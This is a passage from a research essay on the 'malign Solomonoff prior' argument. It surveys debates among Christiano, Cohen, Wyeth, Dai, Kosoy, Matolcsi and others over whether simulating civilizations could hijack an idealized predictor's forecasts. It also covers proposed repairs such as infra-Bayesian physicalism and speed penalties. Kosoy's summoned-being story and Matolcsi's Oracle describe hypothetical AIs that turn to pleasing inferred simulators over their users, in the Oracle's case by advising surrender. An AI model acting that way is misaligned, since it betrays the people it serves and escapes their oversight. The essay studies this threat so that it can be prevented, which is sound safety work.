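| The agents guess well which output they can control | 18–150 | 40 |
| They decide to imitate the streams that matter | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide to lie at some point | 1–12 | 5 |
| Total for the agents | | 96 |
| Program that makes the update directly | 18–100 | 30 |

On these numbers, the direct program has a 66-bit advantage. After Christiano asked a clarifying question, Cohen lowered the 40-bit figure to 25 bits, which still left an advantage of 51 bits.

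Christiano objected to both sides of the table. He said that if a short program can search through universes for important predictions, a similar program can search for a conspicuous pattern that a civilization built to be found. He thought the pattern would almost certainly be easier to specify than "an important prediction". In that case, the bits that Cohen counted for the direct program would also be available to the agents.

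He also noted that the last two penalties for the agents, 15 and 5 bits, together mean that only about one civilization in a million tries to manipulate the prior. He found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Part of Cohen's reason was that inhabitants who want influence over the output might mostly want to survive. If they believe somebody will stop simulating them after a wrong prediction, they would expect lying to end their existence. Christiano thought they would not see it this way, because the same civilization exists inside infinitely many programs with different output rules, and they care about the combined effect of those programs.

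Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about agents that try to steer predictions only occasionally. Christiano said that a civilization could try with 1% probability, which would cut the expected loss by 99% and add only 7 bits. Cohen compared this to buying a hundred-dollar pair of shoes with 1% probability. The expected price is only a dollar, but the buyer usually goes home without shoes. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, they hold 99.9% of the total, and if their weight is halved, they still hold 99.8%. This argument is right when the agents start with far more weight than the honest program, but it can't help show that they do.

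The exchange ended without agreement, but the objection had narrowed from a claim of impossibility to a dispute about a few dozen bits. Cohen tentatively thought that searching for messages from a civilization and searching for important data streams differ by only 8 to 15 bits, and asked why Christiano thought the difference was so large. Christiano thought the comparison of lengths strongly favoured the agents, but was more uncertain about whether sophisticated civilizations would want to steer predictions at all. Even if the estimates are wrong, Cohen's direct program shows that hypotheses without agents could also make the anthropic update.

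### Adversaria and Predictoria

In January 2025, Cole Wyeth's *responses to all criticisms of aixi* defended AIXI, an idealized agent that plans its actions with the universal prior. Wyeth called the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the universe whose inhabitants want to influence it Adversaria. Adversaria matters to the predictor only if it might be producing the data, so the people of Predictoria would have to take seriously that they live in a simulation run by Adversaria. Wyeth thought this hypothesis added the laws of a second universe to the ones they needed anyway, a "pure complexity penalty" that no observation justified.

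Wei Dai replied with a case in which the penalty disappears. Let the two universes have the same laws, $P$, but different starting states. Adversaria has colonized its universe and builds a trillion full-scale physical copies of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. Writing $K$ for description length and a bar for "given", the two programs have lengths

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_P \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet} \mid \ldots)$$

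$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_A \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to a copy} \mid \ldots)$$

The laws appear once in each line, because a physical copy obeys the laws of the universe it is in. The copies and the nanobots need no description of their own, since they arise as Adversaria's history unfolds. Dai concluded that each copy should have roughly the same weight as the original, and that a trillion copies should together far outweigh it. That conclusion also requires that civilizations at Predictoria's stage fairly often go on to run such simulations. Dai thought the number of copies would more than make up for the civilizations that don't.

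How much the copies help depends on the form of the pointer. If it is just a location in space, a trillion copies give a trillion locations that work, a gain of about 40 bits. But if the shortest pointer describes the simulation project and then gives the number of a copy, that number takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. A reply under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* rejects the idea that a civilization gets a trillion times the weight by running a trillion simulations instead of one.

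Dai also suggested that Adversaria could keep its influence indefinitely. After interfering with a copy, it can shut that copy down and start a new one that matches Predictoria's history so far, so some simulations always fit the data. This can work for a long time but not forever. A program that has made a false prediction never regains its weight, and the programs that will interfere later must share the weight left for them at the start. That total is finite, so the weight behind future interference must eventually shrink, which agrees with Wyeth's point that moments with short descriptions become rarer.

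Dai's reply and conversations at a conference persuaded Wyeth that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Wyeth now reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to the particular planet and predictor that supply our data. Adversaria's agents also have to find the planet, but they have an advantage. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer somebody built, so under it a stream of data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Adversaria's agents consider only places where someone makes decisions, which rules out stars and dust. They therefore need no extra bits for most of the pointer, while the honest program has to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain.

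Wyeth was unsure whether this saving exceeds the cost of Adversaria's laws, and listed what else would have to be true. Adversaria needs:

- simple, computable laws
- intelligent life that evolves by itself, and fairly early
- inhabitants who care a great deal about other mathematically possible universes
- enough computing power to run many simulations
- possibly, a way to coordinate with other universes like itself, although none of them can compute the universal prior and so they may struggle to reason about one another.

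Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will have to run many more simulations to include it. Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, though it can presumably do so only approximately.

These obstacles weaken the argument less than the length of the list suggests. An obstacle that stops 90% of civilizations adds only 3.3 bits, and one that stops 99.9% adds 10, so it would take many independent obstacles to cancel an advantage of 100 bits. But an obstacle that stops every civilization would defeat the argument, however many universes there are. Wyeth suspects that caring about other mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake. If it is, and every civilization clever enough to carry out the plan is also clever enough to notice the mistake, then none would carry it out.

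Wyeth concluded that even if everything on the list holds, Adversaria starts without a drastic advantage and loses weight over time. He guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Christiano had earlier written that the consequentialists probably make up the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far. Both accept the general form of the argument, so their disagreement comes mostly from quantities that neither could calculate.

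### Competition and computing costs

Christiano argued that competition between agents with opposite goals would limit how much each of them gains but wouldn't make the prior benign. When few civilizations interfere, each can have a lot of influence for little effort, so others have a reason to join in. They stop joining only when competition makes it no longer worth the effort, and by then the manipulators hold most of the weight. Even if the agents cancelled each other out, that wouldn't restore the honest forecast. If half the weight supports a 0 and the other half supports a 1, the predictor gives each a probability of 50%, whatever the evidence in our world suggests. Christiano expected the agents to avoid much of the waste of competing by agreeing on a compromise, though he said few people shared his optimism about such agreements.

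The amount of computation the agents need is a more serious difficulty. Christiano didn't think searching through possible universes would be the hardest part for them. He was more concerned about cases where an exact simulation of history predicts the data much better than an approximate one and takes a great deal of computation. An honest program can run the exact simulation without losing any weight, but the agents have to use their own computing power to run it. Christiano granted that this could make the true universal prior benign on real data. However, he thought the question might depend only on the largest universes, whose inhabitants could simulate ours exactly with a small share of their computing power.

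Steiner considered the case where Predictoria contains a device no ordinary program can simulate, such as a working Solomonoff predictor. The agents can't compute the device's output, but they can simulate what happens after each possible output. This lengthens their hypothesis by one bit for each bit the device outputs. An honest program needs the same extra bits, because it can't predict the output either. So the extra length can be enormous without favouring either side.

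### The choice of machine and the number of users

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. In most uses of the theory, this matters little. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence of bits by at most a constant. Neth writes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate.

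The constant can decide the outcome here. In the example above, the agents won by 20 bits, and a change of machine could easily make a difference of hundreds. One machine could have a short instruction for the agents' universe, and another could have a short instruction for our physics and the camera. We can't use the eventual convergence to tell which machine to trust at a decisive moment, because agents who have always told the truth will have lost no weight to the honest program. Wyeth thinks that choosing a machine means putting in some knowledge of the world, because what counts as simple depends on the language. A designer who already knew our physics could use that knowledge to favour the honest program, but one who knew little would have no obvious way to tell which machines are safe.

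Xu discusses choosing the machine at random, for example by making it depend on very precise historical data. If simulating that history takes too much computation, the agents can't tell whether the user's machine will suit them, and may lose interest in the decision. At best this removes the 20 to 30 bits of advantage they gained from knowing the machine. In the example, losing a 30-bit advantage would raise the agents' total from 430 to 460 bits and leave the honest program ahead by a factor of about a thousand. But the choice has to be among a great many machines. Choosing among only sixteen would reduce the expected influence of a civilization that one of them suits by a factor of sixteen, or 4 bits. The method also fails if some universes can simulate precise histories with little computation, or if civilizations that suit different machines cooperate.

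The agents' advantage also shrinks as more people use the predictor. Steiner split the agents' choice of data stream into two parts, picking out our universe and then picking out one user within it. If only one person in the universe ever uses the predictor, the second part takes no bits, while an honest program still needs bits to single out that person from similar people. If all those similar people use it too, the agents need as many bits as the honest program to single out any one of them, and the honest program outweighs them. In the example, a millionfold increase in users would add 20 bits to the agents' total and produce a tie, and a billionfold increase would put the honest program ahead by 10 bits.

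Steiner concluded, with about 85% confidence, that the universal prior is malign after all for anyone who uses it rarely and for important decisions. Widespread use wouldn't protect everyone, because some users can be singled out with a very short description, such as the first person in a universe to find such a predictor and use it for a decision that affects everyone else. That person is in even more danger if they have never heard of the argument and are certain to trust the answer.

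## Does the problem depend on Solomonoff induction?

All these bit counts are for a predictor that no computer can run, and Xu suspects that the problem might not arise for predictors that can be run. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* attributes part of the problem to the universal prior's odd notion of simplicity, which ignores running time, and adds that a prior so hard to compute may not matter in the real world. Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI alignment, disagreed in a review of the essay. She thinks Solomonoff induction only makes the problem easier to state, and that any sufficiently powerful AI would face it if it describes the world from its own point of view.

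### Kosoy's three conditions

Kosoy's review contains a fantasy story in which someone wakes up without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards. The wizards have spent thirty years on a spell to summon a being of godlike intelligence, because creatures from an abyss are about to break into their world. The being soon understands this world far better than its scholars do, and could easily save it. But the being keeps wondering why it is itself, and not one of the wizards, or a milkmaid, or some water in the sea.

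The laws of the wizards' world don't explain why the being is the one summoned and not a milkmaid. The being then works out that many civilizations in simple universes would want to influence somebody in its position, and would therefore simulate a world like this one from its point of view. Living in such a simulation would explain why it is the summoned being. It concludes that it does, and starts trying to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

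The being never sums over all programs. Kosoy thinks it goes wrong because it meets three conditions:

1. It prefers simple explanations.
2. Its hypotheses are "Cartesian", meaning that they refer directly to its own observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world and exchanged signals with it.
3. It can reason well enough about which civilizations exist in other possible universes and what they would simulate. Kosoy calls this subject "metacosmology".

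A computer could meet the third condition without simulating any universes, because rough statistics about the civilizations would be enough. Kosoy doesn't think a designer can safely rely on removing the first or third condition. Any powerful learner needs some preference for simple explanations, and an AI that can't do metacosmology today may have a successor that can. Kosoy's proposed repair therefore tries to remove the second condition.

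### What the laws of physics leave out

The laws of physics describe things such as quantum fields, not what any particular camera will record. A Cartesian hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule, which translates between the state of the world and the predictor's data. In the earlier comparison of lengths, the honest program's pointer to the camera was a bridge rule. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Alexander Appel say that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

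Simulators can save bits here by using an output channel that is simple in terms of their own physics. Kosoy told Daniel Filan (2022), in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, that simulators might use something like electron spins. If this made the whole hypothesis 100 bits shorter, the AI would be practically certain that it was in a simulation, even though nothing it had observed about the laws of nature suggested this.

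Bridge rules cause problems even when no agent is trying to steer the predictions. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics continues as usual. Another is that once all the pixels are black, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a new value. A physicist would dismiss the second hypothesis because nothing in physics singles out this camera. But a Cartesian hypothesis already refers to the pixels, so adding the exception takes few bits. If it took 15 bits, the strange hypothesis would start with about 1/33,000 of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation before the towel could reduce that fraction. A hypothesis stated in purely physical terms would first have to specify the camera, which could take hundreds of bits.

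Kosoy concludes that Cartesian reasoning gives the observer a privileged place in the world. Two observers can then draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The summoned being has strong reason to think somebody is simulating it, but a milkmaid who knows the same facts has very little, because hardly anyone would bother to manipulate her.

### Matolcsi's oracle

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a disaster that arises from that kind of disagreement, and introduces the universal prior only at the end. In the scenario, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after a decision. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis, first if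 they go to war and then if they give in.

War would ordinarily be the better choice, because the humans would almost certainly win and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust. But the Oracle also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. Simulating only an Oracle and its observations takes little computing power, so there could be millions of simulated crises for every real one in which people consult an Oracle. The Oracle therefore infers that its own crisis is probably simulated.

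Next the Oracle asks why anyone would run such a simulation. One natural reason is to influence real Oracles, which will reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. To work out what the simulators want, the Oracle estimates which values are common among advanced civilizations. It finds that human values are unusual and the aliens' values are more typical, so the simulators probably want the aliens to gain territory. They can encourage this by showing an approving President to every simulated Oracle that recommends giving in, and a disapproving one to every simulated Oracle that recommends war. The Oracle therefore answers that giving in is more likely to lead to approval.

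One reader objected that the Oracle makes an elementary error in concluding that it is in a simulation, and then seeks approval there. Matolcsi replied that, given the story's assumptions, most beings in the Oracle's position are in simulations, and that the Oracle is reporting what it expects to observe, as the humans asked, not seeking approval.

The universal prior becomes relevant when the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the Oracle can't compare them by counting and needs some way to weight them. If it weights each one by the description length of its universe and of its place within that universe, this becomes Christiano's argument. The simulators no longer need millions of simulations, because a single one in a place with a short description can carry enough weight. Matolcsi considers it a distraction to ask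 whether life can evolve in a very small Turing machine, because the simulators could just as well live in a universe like ours and run more simulations.

This version avoids most of the disputed bit counts but relies on other guesses. It assumes that simulated Oracles outnumber real ones and that enough of the simulations are run for the purpose of manipulation. Matolcsi finds the general case for being in a simulation fairly strong but has low confidence in the rest. Several readers doubted that the Oracle could learn anything about the simulators' values, since simulators with every possible set of values exist somewhere. Matolcsi answered that the Oracle wouldn't need to know much, because nearly all simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators want and acts on it.

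### What did the humans do wrong?

Matolcsi finds two mistakes. The first is that the Oracle and its users assign different odds to being in a simulation. In the story, a poor farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anybody would simulate a farmer's life in such detail to influence an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard about him. If there are a million Oracle-only simulations for every real crisis, then from the Oracle's point of view the odds are a million to one that the crisis is simulated. But those simulations contain no farmers, so they give the farmer no reason to think his own life is simulated.

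Making the Oracle take its users' existence for granted would help less than one might expect. Simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with those in the future of a whole universe, so simulators might include the farmer too.

Matolcsi thinks the second mistake matters more. The humans asked for a probability when they should have asked for an expected value, which also accounts for how much each outcome matters. If the crisis is real, the decision affects a large part of a universe for a very long time, whereas a decision in a simulated crisis affects only the small amount of computing power the simulators have set aside.

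Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 999 simulated crises for every real one. Let approval stand for a good outcome, worth a million units in a real crisis and one unit in a simulated crisis.

| | Go to war | Give in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval if the crisis is real | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of approval if it is simulated | 1% | 99% |
| Overall probability of approval | 1.1% | 98.9% |
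| Expected value | 900 units | 201 units |

The same beliefs about simulations lead to both the Oracle's probabilities, which strongly favour giving in, and the expected values, which favour war by more than four to one.

Simulators could still reverse the second result by running about 714,000 simulations for each real crisis. But the good outcomes they offered would then be worth about as much in total as the real territory at stake. Matolcsi regards such an offer as a fair deal, not a trick to get the territory while giving almost nothing in return.

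This repair works best for people who value outcomes in proportion to their size. Matolcsi admits to having no good answer for selfish people, who care about what happens next even in a small simulation. A reader also pointed out that calculating expected values still requires a prior over worlds, which was the original source of the problem. Weighting by stakes makes simulations that take little compute useless for manipulation, but a prior that is badly wrong about which large universes exist would still lead to bad decisions.

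Another reader suggested an Oracle that aims to be accurate in the real world and is indifferent to its performance in simulations. That would solve the problem in Matolcsi's story. The idea is harder to apply to the universal prior, because its programs only print bits, with no label marking the output as simulated.

### Is it a mistake to believe in the simulators?

For a long time, Cole Wyeth would have denied that anyone in this story was being attacked. On this view, if the best available method of reasoning concludes that it is probably in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too. Matolcsi partly agrees, because if the users had the same odds of being in a simulation as the Oracle, they might well want to please the simulators.

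Kosoy's towel example suggests how to tell a sound conclusion from an unsound one. Kosoy accepts that it would be rational for an AI to reason about simulators if the fine-structure constant had exactly the value that simulators like to use and nothing else explained it. That evidence would be available to everybody, including farmers and milkmaids. In the argument about the universal prior, the simulation hypothesis gets its advantage from the low probability that the predictor assigns to its own position, which its users have no reason to find surprising.

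*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* attributes that surprise to the same omission that helped Adversaria's agents. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that something inside the world is computing the prediction, which researchers call a failure to account for embeddedness.

Wyeth compares the result to an argument for a creator. The argument starts from the fact that you are a conscious, thinking being when you could easily have been a rock. This suggests that a conscious, thinking being may have made the universe and taken a personal interest in your existence. If so, you should work out what this creator wants and do it, or the creator might overturn the natural order to punish you. Wyeth summarizes this as "I think, therefore God exists", and Descartes tried to argue something similar. The argument has little force once you remember that rocks can't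 wonder why they aren't people, but Solomonoff induction has no equivalent of this consideration.

Wyeth adds that the surprise is in one sense justified, because Solomonoff induction can't run inside our universe. A robot would have to use an approximation, and it is unclear whether the argument applies to approximations.

Letting a predictor consider worlds that contain predictors like itself is also not enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how to build universal predictors that can give such worlds some weight, but their weights match the Solomonoff prior by design, so shorter bridge rules would still be an advantage.

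Some people think a good reasoner wouldn't believe any of this. A commenter on Xu's essay couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in an argument about simulators, because one would always doubt whether it was sensible to think about the subject at all. The commenter was also sure that no such argument could justify stabbing one's own family. On this view, since Kosoy is a capable general reasoner and isn't on the simulators' side, there is no clear reason why an AI would be.

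Kosoy replied that people lack confidence because nobody knows much metacosmology yet, and that a developed science of it might explain things that nothing else does. On the family example, she noted that surgeons already cut people open for their own good, and that some believers have done stranger things to avoid hell. Her main answer was that she isn't in the AI's position, so an argument that fails to convince a human could still convince the AI.

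A commenter on Matolcsi's post raised a practical version of the same objection: an agent that took such arguments seriously would hand over its money to anyone who claimed to control the simulation, so developers would train the tendency out of any commercial system. Matolcsi agreed that training wouldn't produce an AI like the Oracle and called the story mostly a fun thought experiment. But a system could learn to ignore people who claim to be simulators and still assign too much weight to a simulation hypothesis it had worked out for itself.

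### Could the predictor refuse to be influenced?

A commenter under Wyeth's post argued that the simulators are like blackmailers, who have no reason to threaten someone they know will never pay. The simulators simulate an agent only if they expect to change what it does. If the agent would ignore them whatever it believed, they have no reason to start, so the simulations never exist and the agent is right to give them almost no weight. On this view, the problem comes from the agent's decision theory rather than from the universal prior. The agent takes its beliefs as given and considers only what each action would cause. A better theory would have the agent also consider how other agents respond to the kind of agent it is.

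The reply was that every decision theory needs a description of the situation, and the agent gets that description from its prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis looks like any other belief about how the world works. For example, its model of the world might suddenly predict a terrible result for almost every available action, without any sign of simulators. The agent can't dismiss its beliefs as malign, because that judgment would be another belief that had to come from the same model.

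The first commenter answered that the probability of being in a simulation depends on how the agent would respond to one, and wrote a formula for this. The formula included an operation for "what if this agent reasoned differently?", which neither of them could define. No definition is generally accepted, so for now the proposal only describes what a solution would have to do.

Refusal is even less useful to a pure predictor, because it outputs probabilities and has no action to withhold. Its users would have to refuse instead, and they can't tell from a forecast which hypotheses produced it.

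A different proposal, from the comments under Xu's essay, is for an agent to compare actions by their effects on the things it values, wherever those things are, rather than by forecasting its own experiences. It would use induction only to estimate those effects. Malign hypotheses might still dominate its beliefs about what it will see next, but most of what it values would lie outside the simulations. This applies Matolcsi's advice about expected values to the design of an agent, but it doesn't make a predictor's forecasts trustworthy.

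### Kosoy's repair

Kosoy wants to remove the bridge rules themselves. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, combines two ideas.

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to describe completely. Any world that contains the agent is like this, since the agent can't hold a full description of something larger than itself. An ordinary Bayesian has to give a single probability to everything, including matters it knows nothing about. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered ones follow something the agent can't model. If the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and they aren't, the mistake can stop it from learning the rule for the even bits.

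An infra-Bayesian agent works with a whole set $\Theta$ of probability distributions and leaves the odd bits open. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ whose worst expected loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\text{loss}(\pi)\right]$$

For example, if it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, it judges a picnic as if the chance were 60%.

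The "physicalist" part means that each hypothesis describes the whole universe, without singling out an observer. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that universe where the code is running. It should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. Since the same search works for every hypothesis, no hypothesis needs its own bridge rule, and simulators gain nothing by writing their output in electron spins.

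This requires defining what it means for a universe to run a computation. Kosoy and Appel do this with a function they call the bridge transform. Roughly, a universe runs a computation if its physical facts depend on the answer. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If nobody in a universe ever multiplied the two numbers or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, its history would look the same whether the answer was 63 or 42, so the computation never ran. The definition doesn't work with ordinary probabilities, because an agent already certain of every answer would find that every program is always running.

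An agent's goals can also reintroduce the need for bridge rules. If a designer tells an AI to make paperclips, some rule has to translate a description of quantum fields into one of paperclips, and simulators could exploit that rule instead. Kosoy and Appel therefore define goals in terms of which computations the universe runs.

Kosoy expects this to remove the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, though she doesn't claim it eliminates them. She thinks a simpler safeguard could then deal with those that remain, such as having the predictor decline to answer when its leading hypotheses disagree. A critic in the comments replied that such a safeguard works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones, and that the simulators would still have the anthropic update. Kosoy answered that without bridge rules the hypotheses can compete only over the laws of physics,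 and asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one doesn't.

She also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would reach the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. This would remove Matolcsi's first mistake, because the Oracle and the farmer would agree on the odds. She told Filan in 2022 that she wanted to prove such a theorem, and she has written elsewhere that she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of it.

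The theory is still at an early stage. The 2021 version covers only finite cases and implies that running more computations can never make things worse. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and nothing can be worse for a selfish agent than death, though many people would dispute that. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory, and a year later she reported little progress on the theory's open problems. Ogren's 2025 version uses mathematics that Kosoy devised to allow for extra computations making things worse. However, making the agent's initial beliefs more specific can now add possibilities to its conclusions about which computations are running.

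Ogren says the biggest remaining gap is a theory of learning. Nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent, meaning a limit on how much it loses while learning compared with the best policy it could have followed. Kosoy has designed a method that depends on the theory, Physicalist Superimitation, for making an AI learn and act on its user's values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of this research, describes the method as "hypothesized".

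A sufficiently capable Cartesian agent might also discover physicalism for itself, as one of its hypotheses. AIXI couldn't do this, because it is uncomputable and has no finite source code to search for. An agent with access to a computer could perhaps run short versions of its own code and search for those. Kosoy warns that this might be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". The hypothesis would itself be a physicalist agent with the goal of gaining weight as a hypothesis, so the predictor would be free of the simulators but would contain another agent with its own aims.

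## Does the argument survive limits on computation?

Christiano's agents look for people who use the universal prior, but nostalgebraist objected that agents inside a computer program can't find such people by simulating them, because no program can compute the prior. If a program can simulate those people's universe, they must be using a computable substitute. The agents are then studying one prior and influencing another, and someone has to show that the two are connected.

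### Can the agents keep up with their target?

One simple substitute for the universal prior runs every program of up to $n$ bits for at most $m$ steps and ignores any that haven't printed the data by then. As both limits grow, its forecasts approach those of the universal prior. But if a program that simulates a universe needs more than $m$ steps to produce a civilization, that civilization has no influence on the forecasts, however short the program is.

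The agents therefore have to finish their work within $m$ steps. Suppose their target runs a billion programs for a trillion steps each. The target's computer then takes a billion trillion steps in total, but the agents have only a trillion steps in which to simulate the target.

Nostalgebraist reached a similar conclusion by imagining that the target's computer runs the agents' own universe. That universe contains a simulation of the target, whose computer runs the agents' universe again, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the one around it, because the computer also has to simulate galaxies and other things that don't affect the forecast. The simulation therefore reaches the moment when the target reads the agents' message long after the agents have sent it.

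*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that universes with a lot of computing power could predict users in simpler universes fairly easily. This advantage doesn't help much against a predictor with a time limit, because the universes with the most computing power usually take the most steps to simulate and so are the first the limit excludes.

The agents could get around this by reasoning about the target instead of simulating it. One reader compared them to an expert on a panel of ten, who can guess which signals the officials will trust without building a second government to experiment on. This may be enough for the first part of the plan, since the agents gain weight just by predicting the target's data. Nostalgebraist also granted that they could guess the output channel, because a channel used once will probably be used again. Choosing the right lie is harder, because the agents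 would have to forecast the politics and technology of a foreign world, perhaps over a very long period, without simulating it.

### When an idealization misleads

The same reader defended using an idealized prior. Computer scientists learn a lot from an algorithm's worst-case running time, even though real inputs are rarely the worst case, and they correct for the difference afterwards. The reader suggested that we could similarly assume the agents approximate the universal prior well and not worry about how.

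Nostalgebraist replied that some idealizations fail completely, however small the error. When air flows over a wing, for example, a thin layer of slow air forms next to the surface. If we set the air's viscosity to exactly zero, this layer disappears from the equations, along with much of what determines the forces on the wing. Physicists call this a singular perturbation, and Nostalgebraist thought the universal prior was a similar case. If the agents had the exact prior, the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside, and the analysis could stop there. But an approximation inside their world contains a cruder approximation, which contains a cruder one still, and the result depends on whether this series converges.

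Such a series often converges. A chess program has to consider what its opponent thinks it will do, and what it thinks about that, but it can play well even if it treats the moves at the deepest levels as random. The reader thought the universal prior was probably more like chess than like the wing, but wasn't certain.

A "reflective oracle" can also make the loop exact. It answers questions about randomized machines that can consult the same oracle. A consistent set of answers always exists, for much the same reason that rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium when players can choose at random. But a consistent answer may be useless to the agents. If a civilization looks up the forecast of its own message and sends the opposite, the only consistent forecast is a coin flip. If it sends whatever the oracle predicts, many forecasts are consistent, and the civilization can't control which one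 it gets.

Another reader answered that the oracle could still convey a lot of information. If only two of $2^{100}$ possible actions are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. The exchange ended with a call for a proper mathematical model.

So the objection makes the choice of approximation matter much more, but it doesn't refute Christiano's argument. Nostalgebraist expected that any prior people found useful would favour fast programs. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, so the only prior they would have much influence over is one that nobody uses.

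### A penalty for running time

The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2000, is the best-known prior that favours fast programs. In the simplified form that *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* uses, a program $p$ that runs for $t$ steps gets the weight

$$w(p) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t} \;=\; 2^{-(|p|+\log_2 t)}$$

Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

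In the earlier example with invented numbers, the agents' program was 430 bits long and the honest simulation of our universe was 450. Suppose each needs $2^{200}$ steps, while a third program, a direct model, is 550 bits long and needs only $2^{40}$ steps, or about a trillion. The direct model predicts what the camera records from rules of thumb about light, objects and people, without simulating a universe.

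| Program | Length | Time penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in another universe | 430 | 200 | 630 |
| Honest simulation of our universe | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Direct model | 550 | 40 | 590 |

The agents take 120 fewer bits to specify than the direct model. Once the time penalty is added, their total is 40 bits higher, so they get about a trillion times less weight than the direct model.

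This result depends heavily on the length of the direct model. If it were 600 bits long instead of 550, the agents would win again. Even 600 bits is far too short for a model that has to encode what the camera's surroundings look like and how people behave. A realistic one might take millions of bits, and then a difference of 160 bits in the time penalty would hardly matter. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so it is too mild to rule out a short program that simulates a universe.

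The slow program can also overcome the time penalty by predicting more accurately than the direct model. If it gains a thousandth of a bit on each observation, it makes up 160 bits after 160,000 observations, because its total gain keeps growing while the difference in the time penalty stays roughly the same.

A hard limit on running time is much more effective. A computer that took a billion billion steps per second would need about $5 \times 10^{34}$ years to take $2^{200}$ steps, so no real predictor will ever run the agents' program to the point where it prints anything. But simulating our own universe takes just as many steps, so the limit removes both the agents and our own physics from the hypotheses.

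### What wins when physics is too slow?

If exact physics takes too much computation, the predictor needs approximations, and good ones are long. Engineers' models of weather or traffic, for example, contain many details that aren't in the laws of nature. A program could save most of those bits by containing the laws and a method for working out approximations from them. Suppose the laws take 300 bits, a program that can do science takes 5,000, and a good approximation takes a million. A program containing both the laws and the method would take only 5,300 bits, so it would beat the finished approximation even if the work took $2^{60}$ steps and that added another 60 bits.

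The winner may then be a learning algorithm. Whether its forecasts are safe depends on what it learns and on which of several equally accurate models it prefers, so we have to ask the same questions about it as about the original predictor.

Christiano, Dai and Cohen argued about this while discussing Cohen's design for an AI that penalizes slow hypotheses. Cohen thought that a program for doing science would be shorter than one for doing science and eventually betraying the user. Christiano replied that almost any goal-directed reasoner would do the science if it understood its situation. He asked for a method of finding approximations that no such reasoner could beat on both length and speed. Cohen suspected that the reasoners themselves would end up using simple, powerful search methods, but he had no concrete example.

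Cohen also argued that agents in a simulated world would be slow because their computers would be simulated too, and was 97% confident that this at least doubles the running time. But the speed prior penalizes a doubling by only one bit. Christiano suggested that the agents could avoid the slowdown if the simulated physics had a bug like the security holes in ordinary software that let an attacker run code directly on the machine. This would work like "exec" in Xu's python^10, though it isn't possible on every universal machine.

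Dai doubted that the strength of the penalty could be set safely. If it is too strong, the best hypothesis guesses at random, because that takes almost no time, and if it is too weak, the agents return. A range in between might give useful and safe predictions, but nobody has shown that it exists, and finding it by trial and error would be dangerous. Cohen proposed starting with a very strong penalty and relaxing it gradually. Dai pointed out that this could still overshoot unless one knew how wide the safe range was.

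*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* gives a reason to think that an agent could at best tie with an honest program. Suppose the correct answer is $k$ bits long. Finding it by trying every possibility takes about $2^k$ steps, which adds $k$ bits to the penalty. Writing the answer into the program also adds $k$ bits, so searching for it doesn't lower the penalty. A cleverer search is faster, but the post assumes that it needs extra bits of advice built into the program, and that these bits exactly cancel the gain from speed. The post calls its own argument "very fake" because of this assumption.

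A reader gave a counterexample with a hundred linear equations in a hundred unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. Trying every combination takes $2^{100}$ attempts, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method taught in algebra courses, takes roughly a million steps. The penalty is then about 20 bits for running time, plus the length of a short fixed program, instead of 100 bits. Because clever methods can be short, a program that works out the answer can have a lower penalty than one that stores it. The post concludes that the most worrying possibility is intelligence that isn't mainly search, since a program with that kind of intelligence could be smarter than the process that found it.

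### Can the smallest circuit be hostile?

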